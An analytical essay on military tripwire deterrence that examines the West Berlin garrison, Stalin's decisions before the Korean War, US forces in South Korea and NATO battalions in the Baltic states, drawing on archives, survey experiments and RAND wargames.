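Schelling asked what so few troops could accomplish and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Soviet troops could not occupy the city without killing or capturing thousands of Americans. The president would then have to choose between a wider war and abandoning them in full view of the world. Schelling thought abandoning them would damage American pride and reputation so badly that the fighting could not end in Berlin. The city was also so small that the United States could not overlook the loss of a few streets.

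This argument applies however quickly the garrison falls. An attacker who relies on speed hopes for a fait accompli, a gain seized so quickly that the defender must accept it or start a larger war to undo it. If the Soviet army had taken West Berlin in a day, the Americans there would still have died, and the president would have faced the same choice as after a month-long siege.

Washington needed such a device because its main threat was hard to believe. Slack (2018) explains in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a University of Chicago dissertation, that once two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, neither can easily convince the other that it would use them to protect somebody else's territory. Both sides knew what American weapons could do, but not whether a president would risk New York for Berlin. The strategist Glenn Snyder argued in 1961 that deployed troops reduce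 this doubt because they take away the option of doing nothing.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

A garrison can make a promise more believable in two ways, which the political scientist James Fearon distinguished in 1997. A government ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later if it breaks its promise. It sinks costs when it spends money or effort now that it cannot recover, whether or not it keeps the promise.

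Suppose Washington rates the harm from losing West Berlin at 30 and the harm from a war to recover it at 50. Without a garrison, Washington would accept the loss, and a Soviet leader who knew these numbers could attack safely. Now suppose that abandoning several thousand dead and captured Americans would add 40 to the harm of accepting the loss. Giving up the city would then rate 70, so the garrison would have committed Washington to fight. The speed of the attack makes no difference to this comparison, because the 40 is added as soon as the troops are lost.

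Speed can still help an attacker who seizes a mountain range or an island, because its army can dig in before anyone arrives and raise the cost of the war to recover the territory. If that cost rose from 50 to 80, Washington would accept the loss even after American soldiers had died. This was less of a danger in Berlin than in many other places because the Soviet Union already controlled the land around the city, so capturing it would have added little to Soviet defenses.

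Sunk costs do not alter the choice after an attack. If the garrison costs 5 a year, Washington has spent that money whether it fights or not, and it still compares 30 with 50. The spending matters before an attack, while the attacker is guessing how much the defender cares. A Soviet leader unsure whether Washington valued the city at 30 or 60 could reason that it would be unlikely to pay for a garrison year after year if it valued the city at 30. But a small garrison is weak evidence, because the 7,000 US troops in Berlin were only about 0.3 percent of the roughly 2.5 million people in the US armed forces around 1960.

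Researchers' conclusions therefore depend partly on which of the two mechanisms they have in mind. Slack argues that much recent work treats troops abroad mainly as a sunk cost, and so finds that small forces deter very little, while overlooking the politics that would follow the troops' deaths.

### Deaths that did not lead to war

Schelling's argument works only if a government finds it very hard to do nothing after its soldiers are killed, but governments have sometimes found it fairly easy. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in a peacekeeping force in Beirut. Ten years later, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu. Neither loss led the public to demand a wider war, and the United States withdrew its troops from both countries within months. In October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarines attacked two American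 destroyers and killed 126 people. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

These cases show that a response is not automatic, but none of them closely resembles Berlin. The troops in Beirut and Mogadishu were on peacekeeping or relief missions, and their attackers were militias that would have been hard to punish with a large war. The destroyers were at sea, and no allied city was at stake. A Soviet assault on West Berlin would have killed or captured a whole garrison in a place that successive presidents had promised to defend.

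Leaders also have some control over how the public reacts. In surveys, presidents lose much less support for backing down if they explain why it was wise. Rachel Stein, who studied revenge and support for war, found that a vengeful public does not demand war from a reluctant leader after every provocation. Instead, leaders can use the desire for revenge to build support for war. A president who wanted to avoid a war over Berlin could therefore have tried to calm the public, which might have reduced the cost of 40 in the example.

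But deterrence does not require certainty. In the bank example, a 40 percent chance of losing its assets deterred the thief. If a war with the United States would have harmed the Soviet Union 100 times as much as taking West Berlin would have benefited it, an attack was not worthwhile once Soviet leaders put the chance that the United States would fight above 1 percent. A garrison that raised their estimate from half a percent to 2 percent would have been enough to deter them, even though the United States would still probably have backed down. The same small increase would do much less to deter an attacker who risks only a limited conventional war.

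### What the archives contain

When Schelling wrote, nobody in the West could check what Soviet leaders intended. Archives that opened after the Cold War suggest that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Nikita Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German officials discussed how to keep the East German economy going, stop people from leaving for the West and win diplomatic recognition, and whether to close off access to the city. They did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. Khrushchev said privately in June 1959 that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall at that time. When the Warsaw Pact's military planners met in the summer of 1961, before East Germany closed the border, they worried about how the West would react to the closure.

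The absence of plans for an attack does not show that the garrison was unnecessary. There may have been no attack to deter, but successful deterrence could also explain the lack of plans. If everyone in Moscow assumed that attacking the garrison meant war with the United States, nobody had a reason to propose it.

The archives can still help, because finding no plan for an attack is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a historian starts out thinking it equally likely that the garrison deterred an attack and that nobody wanted one. If nobody wanted one, the files would almost certainly contain no plan, say 95 percent of the time. If the garrison deterred an attack, there is a fair chance that somebody would have raised the idea and somebody else would have objected because of the American troops, so the files would contain no plan perhaps 60 percent of the time. Finding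 no plan should then lower the historian's confidence in deterrence from 50 percent to about 39 percent. The 60 percent is a guess, and a historian who thinks Soviet officials avoided writing down rejected ideas should use a higher figure and lower that confidence by less.

Soviet records show leaders weighing the American troops in South Korea, so the absence of similar discussion of the Berlin garrison is more informative than it would be if such discussions were never written down. But the planners' worries in 1961 show that Moscow took the possibility of a Western response seriously. The recorded discussions do not separate the effect of 7,000 soldiers from that of the American nuclear arsenal, and they end long before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The evidence that the Berlin garrison worked as a tripwire is therefore weaker than Schelling believed, although nothing in the archives refutes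 it.

### When a tripwire might work

Slack's dissertation defends tripwires on two conditions. The first is that the defending country is nationalistic enough to make inaction politically impossible after an enemy army kills its soldiers. Slack considers such nationalism universal among modern states, which would also make the tripwire's signal easy for an attacker to understand. The second is that the defender can escalate by sending enough forces after the attack to deny the attacker the territory or draw it into a long war with heavy losses.

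Slack's cases differ on the second condition. British troops were on Cyprus when Turkey invaded in 1974, and Slack argues that they failed to deter the invasion because Britain could not escalate. In Chad, France changed its deployments so often that Slack could compare different arrangements in the same conflict. France sent troops in 1978 and withdrew them in 1980, and Libya then won. French forces returned in 1983, left again, and came back in 1986 with an operation that relied on air power. Slack also examines American ships and aircraft around Taiwan during the crises of 1950, 1954–55 and 1958, to see whether a tripwire can work if it can move out of the way.

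Slack says his purpose is to develop a theory, and he chose the cases partly for what they could illustrate, so they are weaker evidence than a test on cases chosen beforehand. It is also unclear how much of the deterrence came from the tripwire. A country that can quickly send a large army frightens an attacker even without soldiers on the spot, and the Cyprus case differs from the others in many ways besides Britain's weakness.

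Berlin fits the second condition only through nuclear weapons, because a relief force could not have reached the city without a war against the Soviet army in East Germany. It better fits another of Slack's findings, that tripwires deter conventional war but determined opponents turn to methods that do not set them off. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border and began to build the Wall. Only the deaths of American soldiers would have committed Washington to fight, and neither action required shooting any, so Washington would have had to fire first.

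### Asking the public

Historical cases cannot easily show how much the public would punish a leader for backing down, because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid situations where they might have to. Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, instead used experiments to study this punishment, known as a domestic audience cost. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), he reports that it grows with the level of escalation.

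*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports one of these experiments, a 2004 survey of a representative sample of 1,127 American adults. All of them read about a country that invaded its neighbor and took it over. Among those who read that the president stayed out, 33 percent disapproved. Among those who read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, 49 percent disapproved. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 10 to 22.

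That experiment involved a verbal threat but no troops. In another version, Tomz told some participants that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting, and they disapproved more strongly of the president who backed down. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain, where participants read about a prime minister who threatened a terrorist group and did not follow through. Disapproval rose when participants also read that four British combat pilots had died.

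Both results support the idea of tied hands, but they measure only the penalty for backing down. In the Berlin example, the 40 matters only because it makes giving up worse than war. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down might lose more by fighting.

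Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested support for war itself in an experiment they describe in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person compared five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and 15 features of the scenarios varied randomly. The table shows how some of those features changed support for American intervention.

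| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the country | No troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the country | No troops | about +3 |
| An alliance treaty | No treaty | about +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | about −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | about −15 |
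| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | about −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | about −17 |

The first two rows partly support Schelling, since a few thousand soldiers increased support as much as tens of thousands did. But the increase is small compared with the drop in support when a war is likely to be costly or hopeless. A war to recover West Berlin would have had poor odds and very heavy casualties. If the effects add up, these would have lowered support by 32 points, while the garrison and a treaty would have raised it by 8.

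The scenarios did not include an attack on the American troops, which is what matters most to Schelling's argument. Musgrave and Ward ran two further experiments that included one. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports that attacks on deployed troops increased support for escalation only modestly, and that the increase looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. The difference could matter in a crisis, because bombing the attacker's bases might satisfy a wish for revenge but leave the attacker in possession of the city. Musgrave and Ward published a later version, *The Tripwire Effect*, in 2023, and a Cato Institute program on it presents the results as evidence against the logic of tripwires.

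Deaths during a war can also turn the public against it. *Losing on the Home Front*, a study of the international force in Afghanistan, found that battlefield casualties increased public demand for withdrawal, though the effect was much weaker when a major sporting match dominated the news. In a Defense Priorities poll, *Do Americans want U.S. troops in the Middle East?* (2024), most respondents did not know that American troops were in Syria or under attack there, and respondents said that deaths would make them more opposed to the deployment. Defense Priorities favors a smaller American military role abroad, and people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Still, a deployment the public hasn't noticed does little to commit a government in advance, although West Berlin was far better known than any base in Syria.

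Tripwires are also meant to reassure allies, which is the subject of *Trivial Tripwires?* (Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, 2023). An ally may not be reassured by a small garrison, even one that would bring the defender into a war, because the war would be fought on the ally's territory.

Surveys of ordinary people don't measure how an attacker expects a government to act. Leaders may fear the public more than they need to. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave 47 members of the British Parliament nearly the same scenario as in the American survey. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. That 44-point gap is much larger than the 16-point gap Tomz found among American voters, but the question was different, and with so few politicians the true gap could be anywhere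 from 19 to 66 points. A president with similar fears might have gone to war over the garrison even if most Americans would have forgiven a retreat. To be deterred by those fears, Soviet leaders would have had to recognize them, and authoritarian governments do not seem to reason about democratic voters in the way the theory assumes.

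## American troops in South Korea

The Soviet archives show that Stalin asked how many American soldiers stood in the way of a North Korean invasion of the South. He refused to support an invasion in March 1949, when he believed that up to 20,000 were there, and approved one in April 1950, when a few hundred remained. The two decisions are close to an experiment, but Stalin also kept refusing for months after most of the troops had gone. The evidence is still stronger than for West Berlin, where the archives contain no plan to attack, so nobody can show that the garrison prevented an attack.

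### Two answers to the same request

After Japan's defeat in 1945, Soviet troops occupied Korea north of the 38th parallel and American troops occupied the south. By 1949 each half had a government that wanted to rule the whole country. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, could not attack without Soviet support.

In Moscow in March 1949, when Kim Il Sung raised the idea of invading the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said up to 20,000. The true number was lower, because the US Army had already sent much of its occupation force home, but Stalin had only Kim's figure. He refused, saying that the Northern army lacked overwhelming superiority, that the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities", and that the Soviet Union had an agreement with the United States on the 38th parallel. He said Kim could fight only if the South attacked first.

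The last American combat troops left South Korea at the end of June 1949. In September Moscow asked whether any Americans were still there, and North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 were. American officials recognized that the withdrawal left only a "trip-wire".

In April 1950 Kim returned to Moscow and promised a victory within days, helped by a mass uprising in the South. Stalin agreed, but insisted on speed, so that Southerners and Americans would not "have time to come to their senses". North Korea invaded on 25 June. When Stalin heard that American bombers had been shot down, he sent word to Kim that a faster conquest would leave less chance of intervention.

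Many of these records became public in 1994, after Russian President Boris Yeltsin gave a set of them to South Korea's president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*. The Russian government chose what to hand over, so the set may leave out important discussions.

### Six months of refusals

The table adds the months between the two meetings, which the simple comparison leaves out.

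| Date | American troops in the South | Other events since the previous date | Stalin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | Up to 20,000 (Kim Il Sung's figure) | | No |
| September 1949 | 500 to 2,400 (North Korea's estimate) | First Soviet atomic test, 29 August | No |
| January 1950 | A few hundred | Communists take power in China, 1 October; Acheson's speech, 12 January | Willing to help if the risk is small |
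| April 1950 | A few hundred | Soviet alliance with China, 14 February | Yes |

In early September 1949, Kim Il Sung heard that the South meant to seize the Ongjin Peninsula, on the border, and asked Moscow for permission to move into the South (Tunkin, *Telegram, Tunkin to Vyshinsky*, 1949). Moscow replied that his army was not ready for an offensive and that a badly prepared attack could turn into a long war. It advised him to build up partisan groups in the South instead (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Politburo Decision to Confirm the Following Directive to the Soviet Ambassador*, 1949). The historian Kim Donggil (2011) counts 48 requests that Stalin turned down and concludes that his opposition lasted until the end of December 1949.

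The withdrawal therefore did not change Stalin's answer by itself. Neither did the first Soviet atomic test, which took place almost four weeks before the Politburo refused. The bomb may have made him bolder later, but in 1950 the Soviet Union had barely begun to build an arsenal, while the United States had hundreds of bombs.

The timing fits the speech by US Secretary of State Dean Acheson much better. Eighteen days after Acheson described an American defense line in the Pacific that ran through Japan and left out South Korea, Stalin told Kim he was willing to help. But Acheson also said that the United Nations would resist aggression in the region, and Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". Stalin also kept worrying about American intervention that spring, which he would have had little reason to do if he had taken the speech at face value.

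China's revolution is the strongest rival explanation for the invasion. The United States had not sent an army to save its Chinese ally, and tens of thousands of Koreans who had fought for the Chinese Communists went home to join Kim's forces. Stalin also hoped that a war in Korea would keep China from competing with him for leadership of the communist world, and China could now take on the burden if the invasion failed. When Kim asked for foreign troops three months into the war, Stalin told him to ask China.

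The American withdrawal was still relevant. Stalin objected in September to the prospect of a long war, and fewer Americans in the South meant a shorter one, as did more soldiers in the North. The withdrawal was probably necessary for his approval but not sufficient. He twice asked about the troops himself, which is far better evidence than the lack of any mention of them in the Berlin files.

It is harder to say how the troops had restrained Stalin. By Kim's figures the South had 60,000 soldiers in March 1949, so the 20,000 Americans were a quarter of the defense and could have slowed an invasion considerably. But killing or capturing 20,000 Americans would also have provoked the United States much more than killing or capturing a few hundred. Stalin's remark that the troops would "interfere" fits either explanation. His later insistence on speed suggests that he cared mainly about how long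 the South could hold out.

### The response Stalin did not expect

The United States intervened quickly. President Truman ordered air and naval forces to help the South two days after the invasion, and ground troops three days after that. American infantry first fought on 5 July, ten days into the war. They could fight so soon because the United States already had four divisions occupying Japan. Soviet intelligence and press reports had pointed to a delay of many months.

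Kim's plan still came close to working. His army took Seoul in three days and most of the peninsula by August, but the uprising never came, and the Americans held on in the southeast until reinforcements arrived. The war lasted three years, killed more than 36,000 Americans and ended near the line where it had started.

Stalin seems to have accepted that the Americans might want to fight, but expected them to arrive too late. A tripwire does little against an attacker who reasons this way, because it commits the Americans to respond without helping them arrive sooner. Troops who can hold their ground are a kind of speed bump, and they help even if the attacker doubts that anyone would retaliate for their loss. Suppose the North needs 30 days to conquer the South and the Americans need 60 days to arrive in strength. If soldiers already in place can add 40 days of fighting, the reinforcements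 arrive ten days before the conquest is complete.

The war also shows that a response does little to deter an attacker who does not expect it. Suppose Stalin valued the South at 10 and valued avoiding a war with the United States at 50. He would attack if he thought the chance of that war was below 20 percent, even if the true chance was 90 percent. The United States would then probably have to fight a war that Stalin would not have started had he known the true chance.

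Washington could hardly have corrected Stalin's estimate, because Truman decided to defend South Korea only after the attack. American military planners had judged the country to be of little strategic value. The few hundred Americans there were mostly advisers, who could leave, and avenging them was not Truman's main reason for fighting. The failure to deter the 1950 attack is therefore strong evidence against a token presence without a prior decision to defend the country, but much weaker evidence against a garrison like Berlin's.

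### From the border to Camp Humphreys

After the armistice of 1953, the United States and South Korea signed a defense treaty so that, in the treaty's words, "no potential aggressor could be under the illusion that either of them stands alone". The United States also kept two divisions between Seoul and the border, on the routes the North had used in 1950, so a second invasion would have had to go through them.

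The force has shrunk in steps since then. President Eisenhower ordered a cut from about 75,000 troops to about 55,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026). President Nixon withdrew one of the two divisions in 1971. President Carter planned to remove the remaining ground combat troops, but shelved the plan in 1979 after new intelligence raised estimates of the North's army. A later plan to cut the force to 25,000 stopped in 2008 at 28,500, where it has stayed.

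The troops also moved, and most now serve at Camp Humphreys, 65 kilometers south of Seoul. Seoul is only about 50 kilometers from the border. An artillery brigade stayed in the north. In the Pentagon's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025), the two governments agreed to speed up the return of the remaining American bases in Seoul and the northern part of the surrounding province.

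The move took most of the soldiers out of range of the North's ordinary artillery, so more of them would survive to fight. It also made it easier for North Korea to attack the South without killing Americans. The North had already done so in 2010, when it shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four South Koreans. An international inquiry also blamed the North for sinking a South Korean warship that year, which killed 46 sailors. Neither attack led to war, just as the blockade of Berlin had not. A full invasion would be different, because the North would have strong military reasons to fire missiles at Camp Humphreys and the American air bases on the first day.

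### A tripwire or a fighting force

South Korea has about 570,000 active soldiers and 3.1 million reservists. Americans make up less than 5 percent of the active forces there, compared with a quarter in 1949. They are too few to decide a ground war by numbers, but they have an air force and some of the US Army's most advanced weapons, and reinforcements can pass through seven bases in Japan. General Xavier Brunson, who commands them, told Congress that he was "focused on capability rather than troop numbers", according to Financial News (2026).

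Against a conventional invasion, the force is mainly a small reserve attached to a large South Korean army. Against nuclear weapons it is still mostly a tripwire, because South Korea has none and relies on an American promise to use them. North Korea's missiles have made that promise more dangerous to keep. In the Berlin example, the garrison's deaths raised the harm of giving up from 30 to 70, above the 50 for a war. If North Korea can hit American cities, a war might rate 80 or much more, and the same garrison would no longer be enough to make fighting the less harmful choice. The survey experiments also suggest that this threat weakens the tripwire, since the prospect of heavy casualties reduced support for intervention far more than the presence of troops increased it.

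The command arrangements also tie the United States to a war, though less tightly than it seems. An American general would lead both countries' forces in wartime, but only after both governments agreed to activate the joint command. South Korea wants one of its own generals to take over, with an American deputy. During their August 2026 exercise, the allies finished assessing whether the new headquarters was ready, but they have set no target year for the handover, according to *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (Bahk, 2026).

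American policy is moving further from a garrison that cannot leave. The latest US National Defense Strategy calls South Korea "capable of taking primary responsibility" for deterring the North, with more limited American support. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly said the troops could be used in a "regional contingency", which might mean a war over Taiwan. If North Korea's leaders expect the Americans to be elsewhere during an attack on the South, the force loses value both as a tripwire and as a reserve.

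### Limits on withdrawal

Congress has tried to keep a president from removing the troops quickly. An act for fiscal year 2019 set a minimum of 22,000, according to the Atlantic Council. The acts for fiscal 2020 and 2021 raised it to 28,500, and the act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, restored that figure. The government may not use money authorized by the 2026 act to cut troops below the minimum until 60 days after the Pentagon certifies to Congress that a cut is in the national interest. Asia News Network's *US Senate approves defence bill reinforcing 28,500-troop baseline in Korea* (2025) reports that the 2026 restriction was the first of its kind in five years.

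The 60 days are a speed bump for the defender's own government. They give Congress time to object, though blocking a determined president would take a new law and probably enough votes to override a veto. One brigade in Korea is replaced every nine months, and the government could shrink the force by not sending the next one. Because that requires no spending, the clause's ban on spending money may be hard to apply.

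The House passed a stricter version for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. It would extend the ban to money from other laws, according to Masson (2026), and would restrict spending on the handover of wartime command, but it keeps the 60-day exit. The Senate version covers only money authorized by the act, but the Senate Armed Services Committee would also require senior commanders to independently assess the risks of any cut. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the committee had approved its version by mid-October, and the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

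No cut has been announced. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering moving 4,500 troops out of South Korea, which the Pentagon denied. The communique that November promised to "maintain force and posture levels" but gave no number. Asia Business Daily had reported beforehand that the communique would drop an older pledge to keep the "current level", a phrase also left out in 2020, during Trump's first term. In April 2026 Seoul's defense ministry said the two countries were not discussing a reduction (The Korea Times' *USFK troop drawdown not under discussion between S. Korea, US* (2026)).

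Trump weakened the commitment again that August, when he ordered the Pentagon to substantially reduce the allies' main annual exercise just before it began. Michigan Public's *S. Korea stresses US alliance amid confusion over Trump drill cut* (2026) reports that he cited South Korea's refusal to join the American war against Iran and his good relationship with the North's leader, Kim Jong Un. He apparently did not consult Seoul. The exercise ended on 21 August, six days early, and the allies also scaled back some field training.

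The floor of 28,500 did not stop Trump, because it limits troop withdrawals and doesn't cover training. Less training makes the troops a weaker fighting force. The tripwire has as many troops as before, but its value depends on what North Korea expects an American president to do if they are killed, and Trump had just called the exercises "hostile" to the North. After meeting Hegseth in October, South Korea's defense minister said Hegseth had dismissed talk of strains in the alliance as "fake news" (Bahk, 2026, *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'*). The two postponed the annual defense meeting to early 2027.

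## NATO forces in the Baltic states

An invader could defeat Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania before help arrives, the same danger South Korea faced in 1950. All three border Russia. They belong to NATO, a military alliance whose treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but most of the alliance's tanks are far away. From 2017 NATO kept a battalion of roughly a thousand soldiers in each country, enough to serve as a tripwire but too few to defend it. Since 2022 it has been trying to station forces there that could slow an attack.

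### Sixty hours

The Estonian capital, Tallinn, is about 200 kilometers from the Russian border by road, and the Latvian capital, Riga, is 210 to 275. Poland, from which NATO would send heavy reinforcements, is about 325 kilometers from Riga and almost 600 from Tallinn in a straight line. The only land route from Poland runs between Belarus, a Russian ally, and Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Long-range artillery could fire on the route from both sides.

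RAND, a US research organization that does much of its work for the military, simulated a Russian invasion in a series of war games between summer 2014 and spring 2015. Its analysts and officials from the US armed forces and NATO played the two sides. They moved battalions and squadrons of aircraft across a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometers wide, while rules and tables drawn from combat models determined how far units could move and the losses they took in each clash. The players on the Russian side tried to occupy Estonia, Latvia or both before NATO could respond. NATO had about a week of warning, enough time to fly in aircraft and light infantry.

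*Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, a 2016 RAND report by Shlapak and Johnson, describes wargames in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours. Russia had 22 battalions to NATO's 12. Seven of NATO's were lightly armed Estonian and Latvian infantry, and NATO had no tanks in the field. The Russian units all had vehicles, so they could drive around the infantry, which often could not retreat.

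NATO's aircraft did a lot of damage but ran out of time. If they can destroy 5 percent of the original invading force each day, they destroy an eighth of it during a 60-hour advance. If ground troops slow that advance to ten days, the aircraft destroy half. Ground troops also make the invaders bunch up and stop, which makes them easier to hit.

The quickest tank battalion would have needed seven to ten days, because its soldiers had to fly to Germany, collect stored vehicles and send them across Poland by rail. Even with a week's warning, it might not have arrived until the third day of the war. Larger tank units would have taken at least several weeks to come from the United States. If they took three weeks and had a week's warning, they would have reached the front 14 days after the invasion began, more than 11 days after the slowest simulated Russian advance reached the capitals.

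Shlapak and Johnson proposed a force of about seven brigades, each made up of several battalions, ready to fight on the first day. Three would be heavy brigades with tanks. Light brigades could fly in during the week of warning, but the heavy ones, or at least their equipment, would have to be in the region already. Running the three heavy brigades and their supporting units would cost about $2.7 billion a year. The force could not hold out indefinitely, but it would work as a speed bump, meant to keep NATO from losing the war in the first few days.

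### Objections to the games

The Russia specialist Michael Kofman sharply criticized the games in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East* (2016). He saw no reason for Russia to conquer whole countries merely to demonstrate NATO's weakness, the aim the games gave it. He also found the size of the invading force suspiciously convenient, since it was large enough to take the Baltic states on paper but small enough for a few American brigades to deter. As many as 95,000 troops had taken part in a Russian exercise in 2015, and he expected Russia to bring several times as many units to a war with NATO as the games allowed.

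Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues (2016), in *In Defense of a Wargame*, replied that they had tested the seven-brigade force against a Russian army 60 to 80 percent larger, which the published report had not mentioned. Russia still did not win quickly or with light losses. This answers part of the objection, although an army 60 to 80 percent larger is well short of one several times as large.

Kofman also argued that Russian troops could bypass the capitals, cross Belarus and join up with Kaliningrad, cutting off every NATO soldier in the Baltic states. Any brigades there would become hostages, and he compared them to the British army that the Germans surrounded at Dunkirk in 1940. Several of RAND's Russian teams tried something similar, but most preferred to attack from northwest Russia, because NATO would then have to strike Russian soil to hit their air defenses. The RAND researchers saw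 the threat to the land route as another reason to have forces in place early, but it is also a reason to worry about how those forces would get fuel and ammunition.

The war in Ukraine partly tested the games' assumptions about the Russian army. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), who had all worked on such games, found that the army was worse equipped and worse trained than they had expected. It had supply problems almost from the start, which makes a dash to the Baltic capitals look harder. But Russia invaded Ukraine expecting little resistance, and Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that it would make the same mistake again.

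The army that invaded Ukraine in 2022 would probably need more than 60 hours for the advance. Even if it took three times as long, or seven and a half days, tanks that left the United States at the first warning would still arrive about a week too late.

### A trigger with no good response behind it

In July 2016 NATO agreed to send a multinational battalion to each Baltic state and one to Poland, about 4,000 troops in all. The battalions arrived in 2017, with Britain leading the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia and Germany the one in Lithuania. Each battalion included soldiers from several countries, so an invader would have to kill citizens of many NATO members, much as Schelling thought the Soviet army would have to kill Americans to take West Berlin.

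The battalions could make NATO governments want to respond without making any response less dangerous. Shlapak and Johnson write that after a fait accompli, NATO could assemble an army and retake the territory, threaten to use nuclear weapons unless Russia withdrew, or accept the loss, at least for a time.

Retaking the territory would require a long buildup, during which Russia could propose a settlement that let it keep what it had seized. It could also annex the land, as it did Crimea in 2014. A NATO counterattack would then raise the risk of nuclear war at each step. Moscow would see an attack on the annexed land as an invasion of Russia. NATO would probably also have to strike air defenses and missile launchers on undisputed Russian territory. If the counterattack succeeded, Russia might see the destruction of its western army as a threat to the state itself.

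A nuclear threat would be as hard to believe as it was over Berlin. Threats are also better at preventing an action than reversing one, because giving back a conquest is humiliating. Accepting the loss of the Baltic states could end NATO.

In the Berlin example, Washington would fight once it had lost its garrison, because it rated the harm of giving up at 70 and the harm of a war at 50. Suppose that a nuclear war rates 1,000, and that retaking the lost territory carries a 5 percent chance of one. The expected harm of fighting then rises from 50 to 100, which is more than the 70 for giving up. With these numbers, the tripwire works only if the risk of nuclear war is below 2 percent. Nobody knows the real risk, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make it look high.

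The same risk should also deter Russia from attacking, since even a small chance of nuclear war could outweigh the gain, as over Berlin. This is the best argument for a small force, but once Russia has taken the ground, NATO has to make the next dangerous move, while Russia only has to stay where it is. If the force is still fighting when reinforcements arrive, Russia has to make that move instead. RAND's *Seven Assumptions the U.S. and NATO Allies Should Drop* (2022), by one of the people behind the war games, accordingly argues that defending allies is both more believable and much cheaper than liberating them.

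The political scientists Paul Poast and Dan Reiter argue in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021) that troops deter by slowing an attack, and that their deaths add little deterrence. Stalin's insistence on a quick victory in Korea supports this argument. Poast and Reiter also point to Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990, which all expected democracies to accept a conquest rather than fight a long war. In all three cases the United States or Britain fought and won. These wars show that an attacker can misjudge the response, but they are weaker evidence of whether NATO would fight over Estonia, because none of the three attackers had nuclear weapons.

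A tripwire is also less useful against attacks too small to reach it. Kofman asked whether NATO would go to war over a farmhouse on the Estonian border. Russian troops could seize one without coming near a NATO battalion, and NATO would have to shoot first to get it back, as Washington would have had to do over the Berlin Wall. Mueller and colleagues answer that strong forces nearby would stop Russia from rescuing a failing land grab, as it did in 2014 when its army saved separatists in eastern Ukraine from defeat. That argument is stronger where local forces resist than where Russia can occupy a few empty fields without a fight.

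### Which deployments deter

Two statistical studies have tried to measure how American troops abroad affect the risk of conflict, and they reached different conclusions about where the troops should be.

*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), another RAND study, compared American deployments since the 1950s with disputes between states, from threats and shows of force up to war. It separated forces by type and by whether they were inside the country they protected or elsewhere in the region. Heavy ground forces had the clearest association with fewer disputes, especially when they were nearby and not on the front line. It found little if any evidence that air and naval forces deterred disputes, perhaps because such forces are as easy to withdraw as to send.

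Light ground forces inside the protected country were associated with more disputes, but not with more wars. One explanation is that they irritate an adversary without being strong enough to stop it. But the finding relies heavily on Japan, so it is weak evidence for predicting what would happen in Estonia.

*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) uses yearly data on 45 American allies since 1950. For each ally and year, it calculates the share of the ally's rivals that started a dispute with it. It measures American presence as the growth in spending on US troops in that country minus the growth in total US military personnel spending. If the spending in that country grew by 2 percent and the total grew by 6 percent, the ally scored −4. A second measure adds up the US troops stationed elsewhere, giving more weight to those closer to the ally.

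Allies where American presence grew faster faced fewer disputes, and allies with more American troops nearby but not on their soil faced more. Gartzke and Kagotani think that troops in a country show how much Washington cares about it, while troops next door leave an adversary unsure. The estimated share of rivals that started a dispute fell from 25 to 9 percent as presence rose from the bottom of its range to the top. But that range is very wide, and a 100-point rise in the presence score lowered the odds of a dispute by only about 9 percent. The estimated effect of nearby troops was much larger.

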